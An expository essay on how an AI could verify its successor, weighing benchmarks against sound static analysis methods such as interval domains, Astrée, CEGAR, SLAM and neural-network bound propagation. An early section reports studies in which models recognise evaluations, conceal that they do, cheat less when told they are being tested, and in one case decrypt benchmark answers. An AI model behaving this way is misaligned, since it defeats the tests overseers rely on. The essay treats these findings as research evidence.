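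All these scores measure skill at particular tasks. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions that benchmark gains do not by themselves establish safety, generality or improvement on other kinds of task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues relied on isolated environments and human oversight for safety during the experiments.

### Successors that notice the test

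The predecessor can learn about later behavior from a test only if the successor behaves in much the same way outside the test. The candidate *q* had to run its checker to determine how to behave, but a language model may only need to notice that its situation looks like a test.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers the question may not conclude that it is being tested, and even if it does, it may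 not act differently.

Anthropic's own audit of the same model came closer to measuring an effect. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust their confidence in the audit.

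Models don't always mention that they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for the model before it were 72% and 11%. A model that checked its successor by searching its output for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases.

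Knowing that a task is a test changes some models' behavior more than others'. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognizes as a test would make it look far more honest than it is.

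*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and a wrong description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a correct one. A model's behavior may therefore depend more on what it takes the test's purpose to be than on whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

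Tests of ability have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognized a benchmark for finding obscure facts on the web and decrypted the answers.

These results suggest that the size and even the direction of the error caused by test awareness depend on the model and the test, so a predecessor could not correct a successor's score by subtracting a fixed amount. More tests of the same kind would make the score more precise without removing the error.

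### What bounding adds and what it loses

An over-approximation remains sound even if the successor behaves differently when observed. In the spending program, the analyzer never runs the planner, so the planner has no test to detect, and the $100 limit holds whether the planner treats its situation as a test or as real use.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has to run each new agent to find out how good it is, so it relies on isolation to make that first run safe. A predecessor that uses sound over-approximation can compute bounds before the successor has run.

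Bounding is much worse at recognizing improvement. A checker can prove that *q* scores higher than *p* only if the lowest score in the range computed for *q* is above the highest in the range for *p*. Suppose *p* really scores 50 and *q* scores 80, and an analyzer computes ranges of 40 to 70 and 60 to 90. The ranges overlap, so the checker must return "unsure," although a benchmark would probably reveal the difference quickly. If the programs are coding agents, both ranges might well be close to 0 to 100. Current analyzers probably could not have approved the new editing tools in the Darwin Gödel Machine as improvements, because the tools' value depended on how a language model would use them.

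This suggests using a sound checker to decide which successors may run and a benchmark to choose among those the checker accepts. The true score might still drift downward over many updates, as it does in the six-task example, and a successor that recognized the benchmark might look better than it was. Even so, no successor that the checker accepted could break the prohibition. However, the checker might refuse some of the best successors, and the benchmark would never rank those.

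## Precision, cost and the way a program is written

The number of safe successors that a sound checker rejects depends partly on how those programs are written. The checker may accept one program and reject another that does exactly the same thing on every run.

### Where false alarms come from

Blanchet and colleagues developed their analyzer on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false and trace it to its source. Some alarms came from transfer functions that were coarser than necessary, and some from widening that jumped past a bound the domain could have expressed. In the remaining cases, the domain could not express a fact the proof needed, so somebody had to design a new one.

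The missing fact was often a relation between variables. Typical code sets a flag to record whether X is zero, then divides by X only if the flag is off. Intervals describe the flag and X separately, so the analyzer cannot connect them and reports a possible division by zero. Blanchet and colleagues added a domain that keeps a separate numerical description for each value of the flag. The number of descriptions can grow exponentially with the number of flags, so they used this domain only on small groups of variables.

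Digital filters, which are common in control software, needed a more unusual domain. A filter computes each new value from the previous two, X and Y, as aX − bY + t. The values stay within bounds, but the analysis could not find a bound using the existing domains. The new domain describes X and Y together by an ellipse, X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k. For suitable values of a, b and k, a pair inside the ellipse is still inside it after the next pass.

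### Exact abstractions

Every useful abstraction discards some information. An abstraction is *complete* for a program step if computing with descriptions loses nothing more than that. In the earlier notation, for every set of states *c*,

> α(f(c)) = f#(α(c)).

The left side is the description of the states that the real step produces. Soundness only requires that the right side, the result of applying the transfer function to a description of the starting states, cover the left.

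Signs are complete for multiplication, as Bruni and Gori (2024) explain in *Program analysis*. The sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors, so an analysis can discard the numbers and still get the sign exactly right. Signs are not complete for addition. The sum of 5 and −3 is positive, but the rule for "positive plus negative" must allow any result, because the signs alone don't determine the answer. Intervals are complete for addition when the numbers vary independently, because the bounds of two sets of numbers then determine the bounds of their sums. Bruni and Gori note that intervals are the least detailed refinement of signs with this property.

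This is different from the completeness of a checker, which means that the checker accepts every program that satisfies the specification. Suppose a variable only ever takes the values 3 and 20. The tightest interval is [3, 20], and an analysis that finds it is as precise as intervals allow. The checker still raises a false alarm if the specification is that the variable never equals 10, because 10 lies in the interval. It raises none if the specification is that the variable never exceeds 20, which an interval can express.

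An abstraction can also be complete for some inputs and not for others. Bruni and Gori consider a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number. If the input can be any odd number, the result is at least 1. But the tightest interval around the odd numbers contains every whole number, including 0, so the analysis computes a range that starts at 0. If a later line divides by the result, the analyzer raises a false alarm. With inputs from 2 to 5, the same analysis is exact.

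### The same purchases with a different verdict

The original spending program computes the new total as `t`, tests it and then stores it. A programmer might reasonably leave `t` out:

```
spent = 0
repeat forever:
    r = planner's output, clamped to 0..10
    if spent + r ≤ 100 then spent = spent + r
```

Both versions make the same purchases, whatever the planner returns. The interval analysis goes as before until the range of `spent` reaches [0, 100]. In the next round, the test can succeed when `spent` is 100 and `r` is 0, or when `r` is 10 and `spent` is at most 90. The tightest intervals after the test are therefore still [0, 100] for `spent` and [0, 10] for `r`, and adding them gives [0, 110]. Another round doesn't widen this range, because the test always fails when `spent` is above 100, so the analysis does not prove the $100 limit.

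This answer would be right for a slightly different program, one that called the planner twice, first for a number to test and then for a number to spend. After spending $100, that program could test 0 and then spend 10. An analysis that keeps separate intervals for `spent` and `r` cannot distinguish the two programs.

Better widening would not help here. For [0, *h*] to cover every pass through the original loop, *h* must be at least min(*h* + 10, 100), and the smallest such *h* is 100. The rewritten loop applies the cap before the addition, so *h* must be at least min(*h*, 100) + 10, and the smallest such *h* is 110. Every value that `spent` takes at the top of the rewritten loop does lie in [0, 100], but proving this requires the fact that spent + r ≤ 100 between the test and the addition, which intervals cannot express.

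Polyhedra can express the inequality that the test checks, which is that the sum is at most 100. The program then assigns that sum to `spent`, so the analysis settles at [0, 100] for `spent` if 100 is among its thresholds. Octagons can also express the inequality, but their rule for the assignment must use it rather than fall back on intervals.

The programmer could also keep intervals and change the program's text. The table gives the best result possible with intervals for each of four versions of the purchase step.

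| Purchase step | Behavior | Best interval | $100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `t = spent + r; if t ≤ 100 then spent = t` | original | [0, 100] | proved |
| `if spent + r ≤ 100 then spent = spent + r` | the same | [0, 110] | not proved |
| `if spent + r ≤ 100 then spent = min(spent + r, 100)` | the same | [0, 100] | proved |
| `if spent ≤ 90 then spent = spent + r` | stops buying once it has spent more than $90 | [0, 100] | proved |

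The `min` in the third version never changes a value when the program runs. It is there only for the analyzer.

### Why the text has to matter

Any checker that always halts, and that accepts some programs and refuses others, must treat some equivalent programs differently. If its verdict depended only on a program's behavior, it would decide a property of behavior, and by Rice's theorem it could do so only by giving every program the same verdict.

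Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) prove in *Elusive but Coverable* that no list of the programs an abstraction handles exactly can be complete, so designers who chose successors from such a list would miss some eligible programs. A program whose only real inputs are 0 and 10 illustrates their argument. The tightest interval containing those inputs is [0, 10], which also contains 7. For any program *P*, the example program can be written so that on input 7 it runs *P* to the end and then outputs 100, and on any other input it runs forever.

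If *P* halts, the analysis must include an output of 100 that never occurs on the real inputs, so the abstraction is not exact. If *P* never halts, the new program outputs nothing, so the abstraction is exact. A complete list of the programs that the abstraction handles exactly would therefore identify every *P* that never halts, which no program can do. A similar construction rules out a complete list of the programs it handles inexactly.

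Carpenter and Giacobazzi nevertheless show how to list programs that *cover* the exactly handled ones, meaning that every program on the list is handled exactly and every exactly handled program has an equivalent on it. They build the list by adding a filter to each possible program. For an input in [0, 10], the filtered program computes the original's output but returns it only once it finds that output within the interval spanned by the original's outputs on 0 and 10. If that never happens, the filtered program runs forever. In the example, the filter removes the output of 100 because the original outputs nothing on 0 or 10.

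If the abstraction already handled a program exactly, the filter blocks nothing. Otherwise the filter changes the program's behavior, but never on the real inputs, since their outputs always lie within the required interval. So if the designers know which inputs a successor will receive, they need not lose any useful behavior by insisting on programs that the abstraction handles exactly.

That result holds only in principle, because exactness here refers to the tightest description of the program's outputs as a whole, which an analyzer generally cannot compute. By this standard, the two spending loops are equivalent, although an analyzer working step by step treats them differently. An ordinary interval analyzer would also give little information about the filter, which has to run the original program on other inputs. Carpenter and Giacobazzi hope the construction will lead to systematic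 ways of repairing code to make analyses more precise.

### Cooperative and opaque successors

A predecessor that writes its own successor can make the program easier to analyze. It can name a repeated expression, add a `min` that never takes effect, or put a useful threshold into a comparison. If the checker rejects a version, the predecessor can rewrite and resubmit it. Nobody has to prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one, because the checker examines the version that will run. A mistake in the rewriting might make the successor less useful, but it could not make an accepted successor break the limit. Repeated submissions also cannot get an unsafe version accepted by luck, as they might on a benchmark.

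It is easy to make a program hard to analyze. Carpenter and Giacobazzi show that adding a single test to any program can make an abstraction inexact. Suppose a program's only inputs are 0 and 10, and the extra line is "if the input is 7, output 100." The program never outputs 100, but an interval analysis must include it as a possible output because it treats the inputs as the whole range from 0 to 10. The test adds very little to the running time, so an author who wants to hide how a program works could add many such lines.

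Obscure code of this kind can cause a sound checker to reject a harmless successor, though it cannot cause the checker to accept a harmful one. Training can have the same effect even when nobody intends to obscure anything. A trained successor may stay within a budget because of how thousands of numerical parameters interact, with no line that compares total spending to a limit. Rejection is not evidence that such a successor would overspend. Its designers can add the missing comparison if all purchases pass through one place, but there may be no single place to add a test for a property that involves the whole computation.

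### Verdicts that are hard to predict

David Monniaux, one of Astrée's original developers, argues in *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* that alarms are not the only problem with incomplete methods, because users also cannot predict when these methods will fail. Because of widening, an analyzer can prove more when it is given less information. Basic widening fails on the original spending loop if the analyzer is given the fact that `spent` starts at 0, but succeeds if it is given only that `spent` starts somewhere from 0 to 100.

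Adding an irrelevant variable to a program can also make an analysis less precise. In one of Monniaux's examples, a variable *i* is always 0 or 1, and an interval analysis can prove it. Adding a second variable that counts how many passes in a row have left *i* at 0 has no effect on *i*. But a polyhedral analysis with widening then loses the upper bound on *i*, even though polyhedra are more expressive than intervals. A designer who adds a harmless counter to an approved successor might therefore find that the checker can no longer verify it.

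Monniaux prefers methods that always find the tightest description the domain allows. For simple loops, such a method can solve equations for the smallest bound, as with *h* above. The answer is then uniquely defined, so any two correct implementations must produce the same result.

This helped in an analysis of processor caches, which store copies of recently used blocks of memory. Some caches, when full, drop the block that has gone unused for longest. The analysis can determine whether a given block is still in such a cache from the set of other blocks the program has used since it last used that one, regardless of their order. This abstraction is exact for that question. By comparing its results with those of a slower exact method, Monniaux and colleagues found a subtle bug in their implementation. On many examples, the exact analysis also reduced the total time needed to bound a program's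 running time, because it left fewer possibilities for later stages to check.

Exact methods also have limits. The cache analysis is exact only for a simplified program that ignores the data, and many of the general methods don't scale well. When Monniaux wrote in 2023, nobody knew of an algorithm that decides whether a suitable description exists among polyhedra with any number of faces. Monniaux had already proved that no such algorithm exists if programs may test quadratic conditions. Even an exact interval method would return [0, 110] for the rewritten spending loop.

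### How Airbus reached zero alarms

Astrée relies on widening, but engineers have used it to analyze large programs without a single alarm. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, its developers' website at ENS in Paris, reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved the Airbus A340's primary flight control software free of run-time errors in 80 minutes. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), Astrée later analyzed the control software of the larger A380 in 14 hours, again without false alarms.

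These results took considerable work. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe the process for an Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines, for which each full analysis took around six hours.

| Change to the analysis | Alarms remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 467 |
| Widen intervals half as often | 327 |
| Analyze one function separately for each table position | 11 |

The first change required help from Astrée's developers, who added an option after studying a small example. The second concerned a function that divides by the difference between two neighboring entries in a table. Neighboring entries always differ, but the analyzer had only a range for the position, so it could not rule out that the two entries were equal. As in the rewritten spending loop, the analysis had lost a relation between two quantities.

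At least one of the last 11 alarms was genuine. The program checked that two hardware readings were large enough, but then read the hardware again and divided by the sum of the new readings, which could have been different. Delmas and Souyris eventually brought the number of alarms to zero.

Reducing false alarms is worth the effort. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, examining them by hand would take several person-years. A predecessor that has to decide without human help could not examine them, so it would refuse the successor.

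Airbus's record is also hard to extend to other software. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) acknowledges that Astrée cannot precisely and efficiently analyze most of the C programs it accepts. Astrée does not accept programs that use recursion or request memory while running. Delmas and Souyris add that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise, in which case Astrée's developers have to adapt the tool. A successor is by definition a changed program, so a checker tuned to one generation might reject the next for reasons unrelated to safety.

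### Analyzers that are unsound on purpose

Facebook made the opposite choice with RacerD, which looks for *data races* in Java programs. In a data race, two parts of a program access the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. RacerD can miss races, but it checks changes to a codebase of millions of lines within minutes, and developers had used it to fix over 2,500 races by 2018.

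*A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) describes two attempts to bring RacerD closer to soundness. One tracked references that escape the part of the program that created them, and the other looked for different expressions that refer to the same memory. Both produced so many false alarms that Facebook did not deploy them.

Gorogiannis and colleagues then proved that every race reported by a modified version of RacerD is real, provided that the program has no recursion and could take either side of any branch. In their tests, this version made between 10% and 57% fewer reports than the original. The theorem does not cover races that neither version reports.

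This trade-off makes sense for developers, because false alarms waste their time and they can usually fix a missed race later. A predecessor deciding whether to run a successor has the opposite priorities. It can use RacerD's reports to find faults, but it cannot approve a successor just because RacerD reports none. But most AI software is probably more like Facebook's code than flight-control software, since it requests memory as it runs and depends on large general-purpose libraries. Astrée's low false-alarm counts are therefore better evidence of how a sound checker could perform on successors written to suit it than of how it would perform on existing AI systems.

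## Adding detail only where a false alarm demands it

The engineers at Airbus traced each false alarm to its source and adjusted the analysis by hand. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, or CEGAR, automates this work. The checker starts with a very coarse description of the system and adds detail only where a false alarm shows it is needed. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues worked out the method for hardware designs in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000).

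### The refinement loop

CEGAR uses a finite diagram like the one Steinhardt proposed for the states of the world:

1. Divide the system's states into a few pieces, and draw arrows to show which pieces can lead to which in one step.
2. Search for a path from a piece that contains a starting state to a piece that contains a forbidden state. If there is no such path, accept the system.
3. If there is one, replay it on the real system. If a real run can follow the path to a forbidden state, the violation is genuine, so refuse the system.
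4. If no real run can do so, the path is a *spurious counterexample*. Split a piece so that the path disappears, redraw the arrows and return to step 2.

Acceptance is sound because every real run follows some path in the diagram. Clarke and colleagues use the conditions in the program and the specification to define the initial pieces, and put two states in the same piece if every condition has the same truth value in both.

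The replay tracks a set of states, beginning with the starting states in the first piece on the path. At each step, it works out every state the set can lead to and keeps those in the next piece. If the set becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious, and the last piece reached is the one to split. The split must separate the states in that piece that the system reaches along the path, which lead no further along it, from the states that do lead further, which the system never reaches this way.

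Suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each step and wraps around after 7, so that 6 leads to 0 and 7 leads to 1. It must never equal 5. The specification mentions only 5, so we can begin with two pieces, {5} and everything else. Since 3 leads to 5, there is an arrow from "everything else" to {5}. The starting state, 0, is also in "everything else," so the search finds a violation after one step. Replaying that step from 0 gives 2 instead of 5, so the counterexample is spurious.

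The split must separate 0 from 3. Splitting by parity gives {0, 2, 4, 6}, {1, 3, 7} and {5}. Even numbers lead only to even numbers, so no path connects 0 to 5, and the checker accepts the counter after one refinement.

Nothing in the counterexample points to parity, however, and other splits also separate 0 from 3:

| First split | Numbers split off later | Total refinements |
|---|---|---|
| Even from odd | none | 1 |
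| 3 from the rest | 1, 7 | 3 |
| 0 from the rest | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |

Clarke and colleagues group the states in neither group with those that lead further along the path. In this example, their rule isolates 0 and needs four refinements. They prove that finding the split with the fewest new pieces is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their program uses a reasonable split instead.

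### When the loop ends

If the system has finitely many states, the loop must end in either a proof or a genuine violation, because each refinement adds at least one piece and there can never be more pieces than states. This may still take far too long. If the counter wraps around after 999,999, splitting by parity still works in one refinement, but splitting off 3 by itself leads to 499,999 refinements.

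With infinitely many states, the loop can run forever. Suppose the counter never wraps around and its possible values include every negative number. After splitting off 3, the checker has to split off 1, then −1, then −3 and so on forever, although tracking parity would again settle the question immediately. A checker has to halt, so it needs a limit on refinements and must reject the successor when it reaches that limit. This causes some false alarms but does not affect soundness.

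Refinement can also help with goals that require something to happen. In an example from Clarke and colleagues, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the goal is for it always to turn red again. If one piece contains both green and yellow, the step from green to yellow becomes an arrow from that piece to itself, so the diagram allows the light to stay there forever. The room heater had the same problem with its "cold" piece. Separating green from yellow removes the loop. The checker can replay an endless loop in finitely many steps, because a run that visits a piece more times than the piece has states must repeat a state.

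Clarke and colleagues tested their program on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches, which each store one bit, so the design has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁵⁰) states. Two existing checkers could not handle it. The new program needed three refinements and found a bug nobody had noticed.

### Replaying a path on a costly successor

Replay uses simulation, but it does not have to cover every situation because the counterexample describes one suspicious, finite sequence of events. The path through the diagram lists only pieces, so the predecessor still has to find actual inputs that make the successor follow it, or show that there are none. It also has to put the successor into the right internal state and control any random choices. Since the violation may be genuine, the replay must record the successor's actions without letting them take effect.

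If the successor is a large model, checking each step of a path may require a full run of that model. A hundred refinements, each checking a path of a thousand steps, could take 100,000 runs. The predecessor can set a budget and refuse the successor when the budget runs out.

The checker could also skip the replay and refine after every counterexample. This would waste effort on genuine violations, but the checker would never accept a successor that had one, because a genuine violation remains in the diagram however finely the checker splits the pieces. For the same reason, a successor cannot get approved by recognizing the replay as a test and behaving well. The checker might mislabel the counterexample as spurious, but the next diagram would still contain the violation. This protection requires that the checker compute the arrows from the successor's code rather than from observed runs.

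Replay can also show that the missing detail is in a part of the successor that the checker ignored. In the earlier example, with a $50 limit and a planner that never spends more than $40, the diagram contains a path with six $10 purchases. Running the real planner shows that this path is spurious, but dividing the values of `spent` more finely cannot remove it.

### Device drivers

An important practical use of CEGAR was checking Windows device drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. Microsoft's SLAM tool checks that drivers follow the rules for calling the operating system, such as acquiring and releasing a lock in strict alternation. It replaces the driver with a *Boolean program*, which has the same branches, loops and procedure calls but only true-or-false variables (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011, *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*).

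In one example, a driver acquires a lock if x > 0, does some work, and then releases the lock if x > 0. SLAM's initial model records only whether the driver holds the lock, so each test in the model can come out either way. One path through the model skips the acquisition but still releases the lock. To check whether the real driver can follow this path, SLAM builds a formula that has a solution exactly when some input makes it do so. The formula has no solution, because x would have to be above 0 at the second test but not at the first. SLAM then adds a variable to the model that records whether x > 0, and uses the new model to prove that the driver follows the locking rule.

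This form of replay covers all inputs that could produce the path without running the driver. It would be attractive for a successor that takes a lot of compute to run, but only if the formula for the successor's computation were small enough to solve.

SLAM is not guaranteed to terminate, because software can have infinitely many states. Ball and colleagues checked 100 drivers against 80 rules and stopped any check that took more than 20 minutes. More than 97% of the 8,000 checks gave a useful result, either a pass or a reported bug. The drivers totaled 450,000 lines of code, and the checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine.

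Static Driver Verifier, the product built around SLAM, also had few false alarms. For one major class of drivers, 90% of the violations it reported were real, and for another, 98% were. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran it after all its other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that SLAM cannot handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, or prove properties that depend on complicated data structures in memory. It succeeded with rules that depend mostly on the order of a driver's calls, for which a few true-or-false facts were often enough. The drivers that produced fewer false alarms used a newer programming interface, whose designers wrote the rules as they developed it and tried to change the interface when they could not express a rule naturally. As with the spending program, part of the precision came from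 writing software that suited the checker.

SLAM also needs a model of everything around the driver, so engineers wrote simplified versions of the operating system functions that a driver may call. If one of these versions leaves out a response that the real function can give, SLAM may approve a faulty driver. *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier*, by Lahiri, Lal and colleagues, reports that the tool produced false alarms or became too slow without such a model, which made it hard to extend to new classes of drivers. A successor AI that deals with people and other software would need a far larger model of its surroundings.

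Microsoft has since retired the tool. The *SDV Deprecation Announcement* names CodeQL as the replacement, which treats code as a database that developers can search for particular patterns. CodeQL works on a wider range of driver projects, and Microsoft expected it to make new checks easier to write. The announcement shows that strong results on one kind of software may not justify maintaining a specialized verifier, though it does not suggest that SLAM's method had failed.

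### Repairing other abstract domains

The original CEGAR divides states into pieces that do not overlap, but intervals can overlap, so an interval analyzer needs another way to add detail. In *Abstract Interpretation Repair*, Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2022) generalize the method to any abstract domain in which every set has a best description. They prove that a counterexample in CEGAR is spurious exactly when the abstraction loses precision at some step along it. If there is a loosest description that makes that step exact for the states in question, their repair adds it to the domain.

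In the rewritten spending loop, where intervals gave only [0, 110], the addition loses precision. The checker could repair it with one new description, "`spent` is in [0, 100], `r` is in [0, 10] and their sum is at most 100," which is enough to prove the $100 limit. It would not need to switch to octagons or polyhedra for the whole program.

A repair can add facts that intervals, octagons and polyhedra cannot express. Bruni and colleagues consider a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 5, with the specification that the total never exceeds 15. Standard analyses with each of those three domains fail to prove it. Starting from intervals, the repair adds five descriptions. One of them is that the total so far is at most i(i − 1)/2 when the next number to add is *i*. At the end *i* is 6, which gives the required bound of 15.

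The implementation is only a proof of concept, because it represents each description by listing the states it covers. A practical tool would need a compact way to represent and compare the new descriptions, which Bruni and colleagues leave as a challenge.

### Merging neurons

For a neural network, a checker can start with a smaller network that over-approximates the original. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons to build the smaller network and split them again when they find a spurious counterexample. They consider networks with one output and specifications that require the output to stay within an upper limit. Adding a few neurons often reduces more complicated specifications to this form. The smaller network's output must be at least as high as the original's on every input, so if it stays within the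 limit, the original's does too.

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with 0. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, and three neurons compute *x*, 2*x* and 4*x*. The output is their sum, 7*x*, and must not exceed 10. The method merges the three neurons into one. The merged neuron has the largest of their incoming weights, 4, and the sum of their outgoing weights, 3. The smaller network therefore outputs 12*x*, which exceeds the limit when *x* is 1. The original network outputs 7 on that input, so the counterexample is spurious.

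The method then splits off the neuron whose incoming weight and value differ most from those of the merged neuron, which here is the neuron that computes *x*. The new network outputs x + 2(4x) = 9x, which never exceeds 10. This proves the specification with two neurons instead of three.

Raising a neuron's value can raise the output through one connection and lower it through another, so the method first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies, sorted by the sign of their outgoing weights and by whether they raise or lower the final output. It merges only neurons of the same type in the same layer, taking the largest incoming weights for neurons that raise the output and the smallest for those that lower it. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. The loop must end if the underlying verifier always halts, because splitting merged neurons enough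 times restores a network equivalent to the original.

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 310 neurons, 300 of them hidden, and the preparatory step can increase the hidden neurons to 1,200. The table compares the Marabou verifier with and without merging, under a limit of 20 hours per query. The collision-avoidance queries test requirements specific to the task, and the robustness queries test whether a small change to an input can change the advice. The median times cover only queries that both versions solved.

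| | Collision avoidance (90 queries) | Robustness (900 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Average neurons in the final merged network | 385 | 104.4 |

Merging greatly reduced the typical time for both kinds of query, but with it the verifier solved 88 fewer robustness queries. Repeated refinement can take longer than checking the original network directly, so it would make sense to run both versions in parallel. The final networks for the collision-avoidance queries were larger on average than the originals, yet still much easier to verify. Elboher and colleagues suggest this is because many neurons remained merged.

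In their experiments, merging as far as possible was almost always faster than stopping once the smaller network violated the specification on sample inputs, though they had expected stopping early to help. Merging further probably required more refinements, but each query was easier. This favors starting with a very coarse description, at least for networks of this size.

Later researchers changed how to choose the neurons to merge and what to refine. *DeepAbstract* (2020) groups neurons that behave similarly on some inputs and shows how to transfer verification results from the smaller network to the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merged networks to prove that a chosen set of input features determines a classification, even if the other features vary within a limit. It also points out that rebuilding the network at each refinement may not tighten the bounds, because a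 less heavily merged network may merge different neurons. Merging only neurons that the previous network had already merged avoids this.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) refines the bounds on neurons' values and leaves the network's structure unchanged. When a counterexample is spurious, the method identifies the neurons whose loose bounds helped produce it and splits the problem into cases at those neurons. On the standard image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10, it used fewer cases and took less time than established methods.

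## Bounding what a neural network can output

Merging neurons makes a network smaller, but the checker still needs a way to bound the smaller network's outputs. It would need the same to account for the spending program's planner if that planner were a neural network. In both cases, the analyzer needs transfer functions for the network's layers.

In a typical layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. A common choice, also used in the merged networks, is ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves others unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

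A trained network is in one way an unusually easy program to analyze. It has no loops and a fixed size, so an analyzer can finish in one pass, layer by layer. The analyzer never needs widening, the step that lost the $100 limit in the spending loop.

In another way, a network is a hard program to analyze. Every ReLU is a branch, and a neuron is *unstable* if its ReLU could go either way on the inputs being considered. With 300 unstable neurons, there may be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of branches. Engineers at Airbus could trace a false alarm to a particular division and work out which relation the analyzer had missed, but a network has no named quantities or comparisons to suggest such a relation.

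A specification for a network usually consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Researchers have mostly studied *local robustness*, which requires a network to give the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given one. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) gives an example of a failure, in which turning a single pixel green in a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light makes a network classify the light as green.

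### Intervals and lost dependencies

The simplest analysis stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. For a weighted sum, it combines the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights to get the new lower bound, and does the reverse for the upper bound. For a ReLU with input in [l, u], the output lies in [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The same calculation with midpoints and half-widths takes two passes through the weights, which is about as much computation as running the network on two inputs.

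Consider a network with two ReLU neurons and one input:

> y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies in [−1, 1].

At most one of the two terms is above 0 for any given *x*, so *y* is the absolute value of *x* and lies in [0, 1]. Interval analysis gives the looser range [0, 2], because both *x* and −*x* lie in [−1, 1] and each ReLU therefore outputs a value in [0, 1]. If the specification required *y* to stay below 1.5, the checker would raise a false alarm.

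For *y* to equal 2, *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same input, just as they didn't record that both terms of X − 0.2X contain the same X. In a deep network, the bounds tend to get looser with each layer, because each layer's bounds are computed from the already loose bounds of the previous layer.

### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* keeps some of these dependencies. The analysis writes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of variables that each range over [−1, 1]:

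> value = d₀ + d₁ε₁ + … + dₘεₘ

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) explains that the description captures correlations between neurons by letting different neurons share the same variables. Weighted sums are now exact, so X − 0.2X gives 0.8X.

ReLU is not linear, so the analyzer has to replace it with something looser that it can express, which is called a *relaxation*. For an unstable neuron with input between *l* and *u*, the zonotope rule uses the band between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). In the example the slope is ½, and ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + ½. The analyzer introduces a new variable for the unknown position within the band:

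> ReLU(x) = x/2 + ¼ + ε₁/4
> ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + ¼ + ε₂/4

Adding the two lines cancels *x* and leaves ½ + ε₁/4 + ε₂/4, which lies in [0, 1], the exact range of *y*. But each unstable neuron adds a variable, so the descriptions grow longer as the analysis moves through the network.

### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN, two mathematically identical methods, don't require the two lines to be parallel. They store a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each neuron, along with two numbers as in interval analysis. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, write out all of DeepPoly in about 20 lines. Its rule for a ReLU with input *x* between *l* and *u* has three cases:

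- If *l* is at least 0, the output is exactly *x*.
- If *u* is at most 0, the output is exactly 0.
- Otherwise, the output is at least 0 and at most u(x − l)/(u − l).

In the example, the upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x), which add up to 1. The lower bounds add up to 0, so the analysis gives [0, 1].

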